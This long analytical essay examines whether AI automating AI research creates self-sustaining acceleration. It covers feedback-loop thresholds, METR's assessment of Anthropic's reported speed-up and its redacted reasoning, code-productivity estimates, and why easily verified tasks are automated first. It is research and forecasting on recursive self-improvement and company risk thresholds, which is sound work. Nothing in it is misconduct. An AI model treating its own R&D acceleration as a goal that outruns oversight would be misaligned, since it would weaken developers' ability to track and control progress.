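| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
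|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row the threshold falls below 9%, so a fourfold uplift, taken at face value, would already be enough to sustain the speed-up. I would not put much weight on that row, because it uses the most favourable figure for both quantities. But it does limit the conclusion "below the threshold" to the central estimates. Those estimates could also be too favourable. If companies now run far more AI researchers than they did in 2024, research effort is growing faster than the calibration assumes, and the same growth in efficiency would imply a lower return.

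The elasticity of 6.5 would be wrong if better algorithms couldn't substitute for more compute. There is evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which algorithms improve capability only as long as training compute grows with them. In that case, once compute stops growing, capability levels off however good the algorithms get. More hopefully, they also suggest that companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have ever more compute, and that AI working with a fixed supply might look for methods that suit small runs instead.

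They expect u to rise, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points would not show this change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of those points, the recent gain per point would already be at the threshold. In their note for METR, they call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

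### A doubling is not yet an explosion

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress for as long as companies keep adding researchers and chips. If P is the product of the three terms, a 1% gain in capability from outside inputs leads to research that eventually adds another P%, which leads to a further P²%, and so on, for a total gain of 1/(1 − P)%. The loop therefore doubles the long-run growth of capability at P = 0.5 and multiplies it by about 2.3 at P = 0.56, the value that follows from the fourfold uplift. Growth settles at a higher rate but doesn't keep rising unless P does.

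In November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. In the simple model, a loop with P a little above 0.4 would eventually produce an AI contribution of that size. The comparison is rough because growth may not have settled yet, but we would expect a strong loop that is still well short of sustaining itself to about double the pace.

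The same investigation found that staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. A factor of 12 meets the 15% threshold if it took no more than about 16 ECI points to reach. METR warned that these informal polls are not firm evidence, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber in *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı*. Still, if reported uplift really doubled within months, the increase supports the expectation that u is rising.

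A single speed-up in AI progress can also have an ordinary cause. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, drove the change. A new technique like this can speed up progress for some time without causing further speed-ups later. Stronger evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would be a growth rate that rises repeatedly, and by more than growth in staff and compute can explain.

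### Feedback between sectors

The loop described so far runs only through AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector can help research in the others. Better algorithms help design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research and computing power, which creates an economic loop.

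Sectors that can't sustain an acceleration alone may do so together. Suppose a 1% gain in software efficiency raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.7% and in hardware by 0.4%, and vice versa. Alone, each sector has an elasticity of 0.7, so its growth would slow down. But when both advance by 1%, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1%. Two sectors whose own elasticities are below 1 can sustain an acceleration together if the product of their cross-effects exceeds the product of their shortfalls from 1 (here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 against 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). With more sectors, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies growth, must exceed 1.

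In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson and colleagues calculate that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, and that 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in producing final goods, because returns in hardware research have diminished much more slowly. The 13% threshold applies to every sector at once, including factories and chip design, so passing it in software alone, as AI may well have done already, is not enough.

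Their best-known result is that output approaches infinity within six years in a simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. They calibrated the simulation to past trends in AI progress and left out bottlenecks. The simulation and the thresholds both use a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a given percentage increase in AI labour always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce human work becomes.

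That assumption matters a lot. In the equal-weights formula from the discussion of Amdahl's law, with human labour fixed and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 1% more AI labour initially raises output by 0.5%. This falls to 0.09% once AI labour has grown tenfold, and to 0.01% after a hundredfold increase. In the Cobb-Douglas case it stays at 0.5% throughout. So when tasks are complementary, the loop weakens because AI labour has become abundant, and an acceleration that starts above the threshold can drop below it.

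Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth can still be explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The mathematics is correct, but the result then depends on how quickly the remaining tasks become automatable, which is what the two sides disagree about. Davidson and colleagues also point out that just above the threshold, output could take many decades to explode, and they call their result "a statement about possibility".

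For AI research alone, the wider model mainly means the 15% threshold could be too strict. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated only the research loop, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. If better models also bring in money for more chips, progress could sustain itself at a somewhat lower gain per ECI point.

### Friction in the loop

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, expects the loop to weaken as it runs. He writes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that a runaway process would need models that can keep improving themselves, improvements that get bigger each time, and no build-up of friction. He agrees that AI is becoming central to AI development, but thinks friction breaks all of these assumptions and that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

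Part of the friction is that the research AI can automate is narrow. Agents can already run experiments that lower a model's test loss, its error at predicting text it hasn't seen. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful, and a better model is not necessarily better at designing experiments. Lambert thinks that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, which researchers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that AutoML, software that searches automatically for good model designs, caused enthusiasm during his doctorate but never changed his own job. In the model's terms, he is arguing that u is small, meaning that AI systems improve in ways that do little for research.

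Lambert also sees friction in running many agents at once. A researcher who goes from working alone to directing three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day, and he expects AI managers to run into the same problem soon. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He adds that people will still decide who gets a company's compute, though he considers this a smaller obstacle.

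An experiment by METR gives some support to the point about numbers. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow problem, so they can't show how steeply returns decline in general, but they cast doubt on the assumption that human and AI research face the same diminishing returns.

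However, these results concern the returns to running more copies of a given model. The core loop also depends on each generation being better than the last, and a better model may find improvements that no number of older copies would have found. Lambert's argument holds only if friction grows faster than models improve, and he estimates neither. The condition for a self-sustaining speed-up already allows for diminishing returns, so their existence doesn't show that the condition fails.

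Lambert's forecast of linear progress is also hard to compare with the model, because whether progress is linear depends on the scale. If the ECI kept rising by the same number of points each year, he could call the trend linear. Cunningham and colleagues would count it as exponential growth in capability as they define it, which is exactly on the boundary between slowing down and speeding up.

METR's study of Anthropic is some evidence against Lambert's view, since it found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The blogger thezvi finds the study convincing but regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding of a doubled pace applies to "well-specified tasks", as Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes it. If Lambert is right that the friction lies mostly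 in work without a single clear score, a measure of progress on well-specified tasks would largely miss it.

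## Whether automation has sped up research at AI companies

The feedback argument holds only if automating tasks speeds up research and faster research produces better AI sooner. Anthropic has published figures on the code AI writes, the research it contributes to, and the pace at which new models improve. METR has independently checked the last of these. The gain shrinks from eight times as much code at the first stage to roughly twice the pace of progress at the last.

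### Code

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic measured this with its own attribution system and considers the figure conservative, because the system misses some of Claude's code and other software automatically generated some of the remaining code.

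The share of code written by AI depends heavily on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have publicly claimed 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes an earlier 90% claim by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. It estimates that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines at the time, but that its share of all code that was even slightly useful, including scripts run only once, was probably closer to 90%.

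Even an accurate figure for the share of code Claude writes doesn't show that more work gets done, since Claude could write 80% of a codebase that grows no faster than before. Output per engineer is more informative. At Anthropic, merged lines of code per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

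### From code to research

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code means less than eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher and the first author of the time-horizon study, worked out how much less. Suppose that coding used to fill half of a researcher's time, that the new code is as good as the old, and that AI has not sped up the rest of the work at all. A Cobb-Douglas function then gives:

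uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This result barely depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work. If substitution is hard, extra code is worth little and researchers shift their time to other work. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding vastly more productive, which would also free up a lot of time. If substitution is easy, they spend most of the day coding, and a modest gain per hour is enough to explain the figure. Kwa's calculations show how these effects offset each other:

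| σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If σ were 0, as in Amdahl's law, where tasks are combined in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Kwa also considers it reasonable to assume that researchers code less than 23 times as fast as before and still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which implies that σ is at least 0.5. This bound would be useful because there is little direct evidence about substitution between research tasks. But the argument assumes that people write code only when it is worth their time. If they write more because it has become easy and fun, the amount of code could grow eightfold even if other work strictly limits the research.

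The share of time that coding used to take affects the uplift much more than σ does. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. At 30%, the same formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3.

AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In an early 2025 METR trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, developers added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it (95% confidence interval, based on ten developers). Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, reduces it to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2. Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all of a project's tasks depend on one another and redoing an entire statistical analysis for a single check.

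But if AI made the non-coding work just 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### Speed and value

AI can speed up tasks more than it increases the value of the work. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but doesn't help the project much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about speed and value between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. On one of the value questions, the median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026.

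Even the lower figures may well be overestimates. METR's own staff, who know its earlier findings on this kind of error, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

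Such errors can be large. In the early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have now, and the tools were much weaker. Kwa reports that METR could not measure the gain with a new trial because developers had come to strongly prefer working with AI.

Research on ordinary software development also shows a gap between activity and finished work. He and colleagues (2026) found that 802 developers made 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised releases, the finished versions that go out to users, by only 30%. If there is a similar gap between writing code and finishing research at AI companies, an eightfold increase in code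 could come with a much smaller gain in research.

### Finished experiments and the share that Claude leads

Anthropic has more direct evidence about research tasks, though much of it comes from work with a clear score. The company gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while the code still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

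Favaro and Clark warn against reading the figure of 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison between models is more informative and shows very fast progress at the kind of task that AI should master first according to the selection argument.

In another experiment, agents carried out a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a total of 800 hours of work, using compute costing about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models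 that Anthropic uses. The transfer problem matters most here, because the feedback argument depends on discoveries that improve the next such model.

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any error in how Claude judges its own contribution would carry over into the index.

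A higher automation level also doesn't show how much time the company saves. If the 26% were a share of the original working time and now took no time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. To double the pace, the other 74% would have to go about 1.5 times as fast as well. A large speed-up would therefore have to come mostly from work that people and AI do together. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that R&D advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

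People remain closely involved at OpenAI too. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company reported that people had to intervene in more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that needs help can still save a researcher hours, but the researcher has to stay available and understand the work well enough to help.

### From research to faster progress

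Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI has sped up its progress rose during 2026. In April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it judged the effect "well short of" a sustained doubling and said the gains were mostly in engineering execution, not research judgment. Around the same time, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much.

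Anthropic's public risk report from August described a significant speed-up that had not yet reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less clear-cut and gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

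The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because a company's safety commitments depend on such thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked how much AI R&D might accelerate before full automation.

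The best evidence on actual progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR had access to the company's data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

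thezvi argues that the internal models' scores kept rising at the faster rate, so progress did not just jump once at Claude Mythos and otherwise continue at its old rate. Without those models, a sceptic could still read the results that way. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is, and that an index of easily verified tasks could exaggerate the real improvement.

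The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. A company could improve its models faster by increasing its training compute faster, and Todd had raised this possibility for one of the signs of acceleration in the spring. METR is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

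If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This fits the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Anthropic and its outside reviewers therefore differ less than the phrases "no doubling" and "twice as fast" suggest.

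Outsiders can't check the 80% because of Anthropic's redactions, and even people who saw the hidden evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and could help other companies go faster too. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

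METR's finding of no major bottlenecks is weaker evidence than it seems because it covers only the next 12 months. Infobae also reports that METR is not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

### Do the figures fit together?

A rough consistency check is to convert estimates of researcher uplift into a speed-up of research as a whole. Kwa cites a formula in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The discussion of self-sustaining acceleration used an exponent of about one third for labour instead. With compute unchanged, the two exponents give:

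| Estimate of uplift | Factor | Research speed-up, exponent 0.55 | Research speed-up, exponent 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, by value | 1.4 to 2 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Kwa, from merged code | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

Uplift would have to be about 2.7 with the larger exponent, or about 5 with the smaller one, for AI to make research 1.7 times as fast. Both figures are probably too low. Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster research does not speed up directly, so research would have to speed up by more than progress does.

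METR's result is therefore compatible with researchers being several times as productive as they would be without AI. It gives less support to the twelvefold gain that staff reported in October. METR considered those answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because a company may not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

Naam's more sceptical reading from September fits METR's central estimate less well. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat and estimated a shortfall of a factor of 5 to 10. In the simple model of the loop, that shortfall means AI adds only about 11 to 25% to the long-run pace of progress, whereas METR's central figures imply roughly 70%. If METR is right, the loop at Anthropic is considerably stronger than Naam supposed. His view is still consistent with the low end of METR's range, though, and METR's finding about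 Anthropic doesn't show that he misread OpenAI's figures.

### Where the rest of the gain goes

Favaro and Clark report that human code review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic as the company produces more code. This can't explain all of the loss, because the eightfold figure counts only merged code and so already excludes code waiting for review. Review can still slow research by taking up time that people would otherwise spend on experiments and ideas. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change as well. In a retrospective test, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which human reviewers had missed. Claude's checks therefore improve on human review alone, but they aren't good enough to replace people.

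The extra work may also be worth less than the work people already did. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The gain is very large if measured in time saved, but Anthropic had not considered the errors important enough to spend four years of an engineer's time on them. Respondents to METR's survey also reported a much larger gain in speed than in value. Weak demand could have a similar effect on ordinary software if companies can write more features than their users want, but slow reviews and testing could equally explain the gap between coding activity and releases.

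AI may also help least with the parts of research that matter most. In one version of Kwa's model, people using AI write low-stakes code 9 to 45 times as fast, but high-stakes code only 2 to 4 times as fast. These figures are only illustrative, because Kwa assumed rather than measured that AI helps much less with high-stakes code. But Favaro and Clark say that Claude is still far behind skilled people at choosing goals.

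Each explanation has different implications for the feedback argument. If review is the main obstacle, AI that checks work more reliably would recover much of the lost gain. If the extra code has little value, producing more of it will add little. If progress now depends mostly on choosing the right goals, the selection side is right about what limits it. A shortage of compute would limit research even if AI did all of this work well.

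Favaro and Clark argue that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good research judgment. They say that most advances are incremental and that people who only set directions can steer far more work than before. The second point supports a large one-time speed-up more clearly than a compounding one. Once AI does nearly everything except set directions, making it better at the same tasks saves little more time, unless it also helps people choose directions faster or better.

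The companies hold most of the data that could distinguish between these explanations. Kwa suggests measuring how much of their time researchers now spend coding, which would show how much other work slows them down. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide R&D spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The last figure would be the most useful for testing the feedback argument, because it counts discoveries instead of code. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish, within weeks, its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

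## Why tasks that are easy to specify and check are automated first

Much of the research work that AI does well can be clearly scored, such as making training code run faster without breaking it. There are three reasons to expect this. First, AI learns fastest from attempts that a program can score. Second, people hand over work that is easy to explain and check. Third, tests of AI need answers that somebody can mark, so progress on other work mostly goes unrecorded. The first reason affects what AI can do and the second affects what people let it do, but the third affects only what people know about AI.

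### Training needs a score for every attempt

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and is more like practice. Suppose the exercise is to write a program that finds the median of a list of numbers, and it comes with ten lists and their correct medians. In GRPO, a common training method, one round goes like this:

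1. The model writes several programs, say eight.
2. A computer runs each program on the ten lists and awards 1 point if every answer is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose two programs pass.
3. The training software compares each score with the group's average, here 0.25. The two good programs are 0.75 above it and the six bad ones 0.25 below.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make programs like the good two more likely and programs like the other six less likely.

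Patel and Kourabi (2025) add in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that the score can also reward other qualities, such as correct formatting. The model doesn't have to be told how to find a median, but it has to succeed occasionally. If all eight programs fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that round.

According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), an AI practising a task must be able to start again from the same point, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each one. Willison also quotes him as writing that training on automatically verifiable rewards became a major new stage of model development in 2025. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains to more computing power for reinforcement learning, and point out that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the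 GPT-5 series on the same base model. If they are right, much of AI's recent progress came from a kind of training that depends on being able to score the AI's attempts.

Suppose a company wants to train the same model to choose research directions. The model can write eight proposals as easily as eight programs, but no program can score the proposals. Somebody would have to do the research to see whether it led anywhere. If a coding test takes ten seconds and the company runs a thousand at a time, it gets 8.64 million scores a day. If a research direction takes three months to judge and the company pursues eight at a time, it gets 32 scores a year.

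Those few scores would also be unreliable, since a good idea can fail because of a bug. A researcher interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) asked what to conclude when an agent tries a new method and reports failure, since the method may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake. The company can't start again from the same point either, because a direction that was promising last year may be worthless once another team has published the result.

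### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), turned the link between scores and training into a general rule. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions, which the coding exercise meets far better than the choice of a research direction does:

| Wei's condition | Coding problem with tests | Choosing a research direction |
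|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, if they accept the tests | Often disputed, even afterwards |
| Checking takes seconds | Usually | Takes months |
| Many solutions can go through checking at once | Yes | Only as many as staff and compute allow |
| The score closely tracks quality | If the tests are thorough | Luck and execution also affect it |
| Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Yes, by speed or tests passed | Roughly, and only in hindsight |

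How hard a task is has little to do with how hard it is to check. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while anyone can propose a new diet in a second but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. People disagree about which case is more typical. The 2024 forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggests that this may be its author's main disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who, on the author's reading, thinks that solutions are generally easy to check.

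Wei notes that people can make a task much easier to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. So some tasks are easy to check only because somebody has already done this work.

Wei's evidence is not strong enough to justify the word "law". He observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that benchmarks that didn't meet them would have struggled to become popular. That leaves almost no hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison.

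His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones. Here the system scores solutions to the problem people want solved. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes this from cases where only related problems have known answers. In competition mathematics, for example, developers can train a model on old problems with an answer key, but someone who gives it a new problem may have no key. Training on checkable exercises is therefore useful partly because the skill carries over to work that nobody checks automatically, though how far it carries over is much less clear.

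Karpathy gives a more cautious version of the rule in an essay reposted by MarketNews. He says that AI has to learn unverifiable tasks through generalisation or through weaker means such as imitation. He expects those tasks to lag behind, but doesn't claim that AI will never do them.

Scores also help after training. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. In *What's Easy Now?*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that this feedback will matter more in the long run than the quality of the model's first attempt. He therefore predicts that agents will eventually find some system software, such as a database's storage engine, easier to build than websites, even though such software looks harder to people. A storage engine has a fairly simple specification that tools can check automatically, while a website needs people to judge whether it is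 easy to use, and their judgments are slow and inconsistent.

### When delegation pays

Even if AI is good at a task, handing it over may take more time than it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours, AI succeeds 70% of the time, and the researcher redoes the work by hand whenever it fails. The expected time spent redoing it is 30% of four hours, or 1.2 hours. The researcher also has to brief the AI and check the result:

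| | Briefing | Checking | Expected redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to specify and check | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Hard to specify and check | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1.2 hours | 4.2 hours |

The AI is equally capable in both rows, but delegation saves almost half the time in one and wastes time in the other. In general, if b is the time for briefing, v the time for checking, p the chance of success and H the time the task takes by hand, delegation saves time when:

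b + v < p · H

Here p · H is 2.8 hours. If briefing and checking took three hours, the AI would have to succeed more than 75% of the time for delegation to save time. Even an AI that always succeeded would save only an hour, unless the researcher trusted it enough to check less. This assumes that checking catches every failure. If it doesn't, the missed errors make delegation less worthwhile.

Checks that take little human time also make unreliable AI more useful. In the hard case, giving the AI a second attempt before a person redoes the work reduces the expected total only to 3.96 hours, even if the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. With an automatic test, extra attempts take no human time. An AI with a 10% chance of success per attempt would have about a 90% chance of passing at least once in 22 independent attempts.

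The formula may also help explain the earlier puzzle of why people still write their own emails. If an email takes ten minutes to write, explaining the background to an AI and checking its draft can easily take nearly as long. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) similarly observe that the first AI products to catch on produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds.

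The tasks that are easiest to delegate to a model aren't always the easiest to train it on. A researcher can see at a glance whether a chart is clear, which is enough for delegation, but training might require thousands of such judgments. The obstacles to delegation and training can also be removed in different ways. Africa (2026) reports in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that Anthropic blamed its remaining difficulties with automation on a lack of context and tools, and responded with shared documents and better tooling. These can make the model easier to brief without making it more capable.

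### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks also add bias because they over-represent tasks that are easy to score. Suppose half of all research tasks are easy to score, and over a year AI's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on those and from 20% to 30% on the rest. A benchmark made up only of easy-to-score tasks would show a gain of 40 percentage points, while the average gain across all tasks would be 25.

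The benchmark would record the same 40-point gain if success on the other tasks had also risen from 20% to 60%. It overstates progress in the first case but not in the second, and its score doesn't show which case is real. So the feedback side can't assume that benchmark gains extend to all of research, and the selection side can't treat a lack of scores on other tasks as evidence that AI can't do them.

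Africa runs into this problem with formalisation, the work of turning a vague concern into a precise question that researchers can study. He thinks formalisation is holding up most of his team's research agendas, but he knows of no good benchmark for it. His forecast that AI would not transform this work within 18 months of March 2026 therefore relies mainly on researchers' judgment.

Because developers also train on automatically graded tasks, the tasks that are easiest to measure may improve the fastest.

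### Checking without a full specification

So far, specification and verification have mostly gone together, but they can come apart. In a remark quoted by O'Reilly, Karpathy says that traditional software easily automates what people can specify, while neural networks easily automate what they can verify. Catalini and colleagues turn this into a condition. AI can safely automate a task i if and only if:

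c_A(i) < w and c_H(i) < B

Here c_A(i) is the cost of having AI do the task, w is the wage for a person's time, and c_H(i) is the cost for a person to verify the result. B is the verification budget, the most the AI's user is willing to pay for checking. The condition does not include c_spec(i), the cost of specifying the task in full, so it can hold however high that cost is. Catalini and colleagues' examples are protein folding and mathematical proofs, where people can check an answer without understanding how the AI found it.

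A full specification in their sense includes more than a brief. When answers are easy to check, the person asking doesn't have to describe the method. For example, a mathematician can ask for a proof by stating the theorem, which may take one line, without saying how to prove it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* adds that specifying the novel parts of a job still takes human effort, even if checking is perfect. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer before a test can check for it.

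In 2024, one of the AI researchers Owen interviewed described telling an agent to raise a model's score from 75% to 80% and leaving it to work out how. He expected open-ended tasks like this to be harder to automate. Anthropic's test of speeding up training code also has a clear score and no prescribed method, and Claude improved at it very quickly. This is only one test, but it suggests that leaving the method open is much less of an obstacle to automation when the result has a score.

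The condition identifies tasks that are safe to automate, but it leaves out several things that determine whether they are worth automating, such as whether delegation saves time. In the hard delegation example, running the AI might cost almost nothing and the two hours of checking might be well within budget. The condition would then hold, even though delegation takes longer than doing the task by hand.

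Catalini and colleagues also say what makes checking expensive:

c_H(i) = w · t_fb(i) / S_nm

In this formula, w is the checker's wage, t_fb(i) is the time until the true result becomes known, and S_nm is the checker's relevant experience. The cost of checking doubles if the wait doubles, and halves if the checker has twice the experience at the same wage. A compiler finds an error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. The formula includes the whole wait because the checker remains responsible for the outcome. That probably overstates the cost of checking research, since a team can work on something else while an experiment runs.

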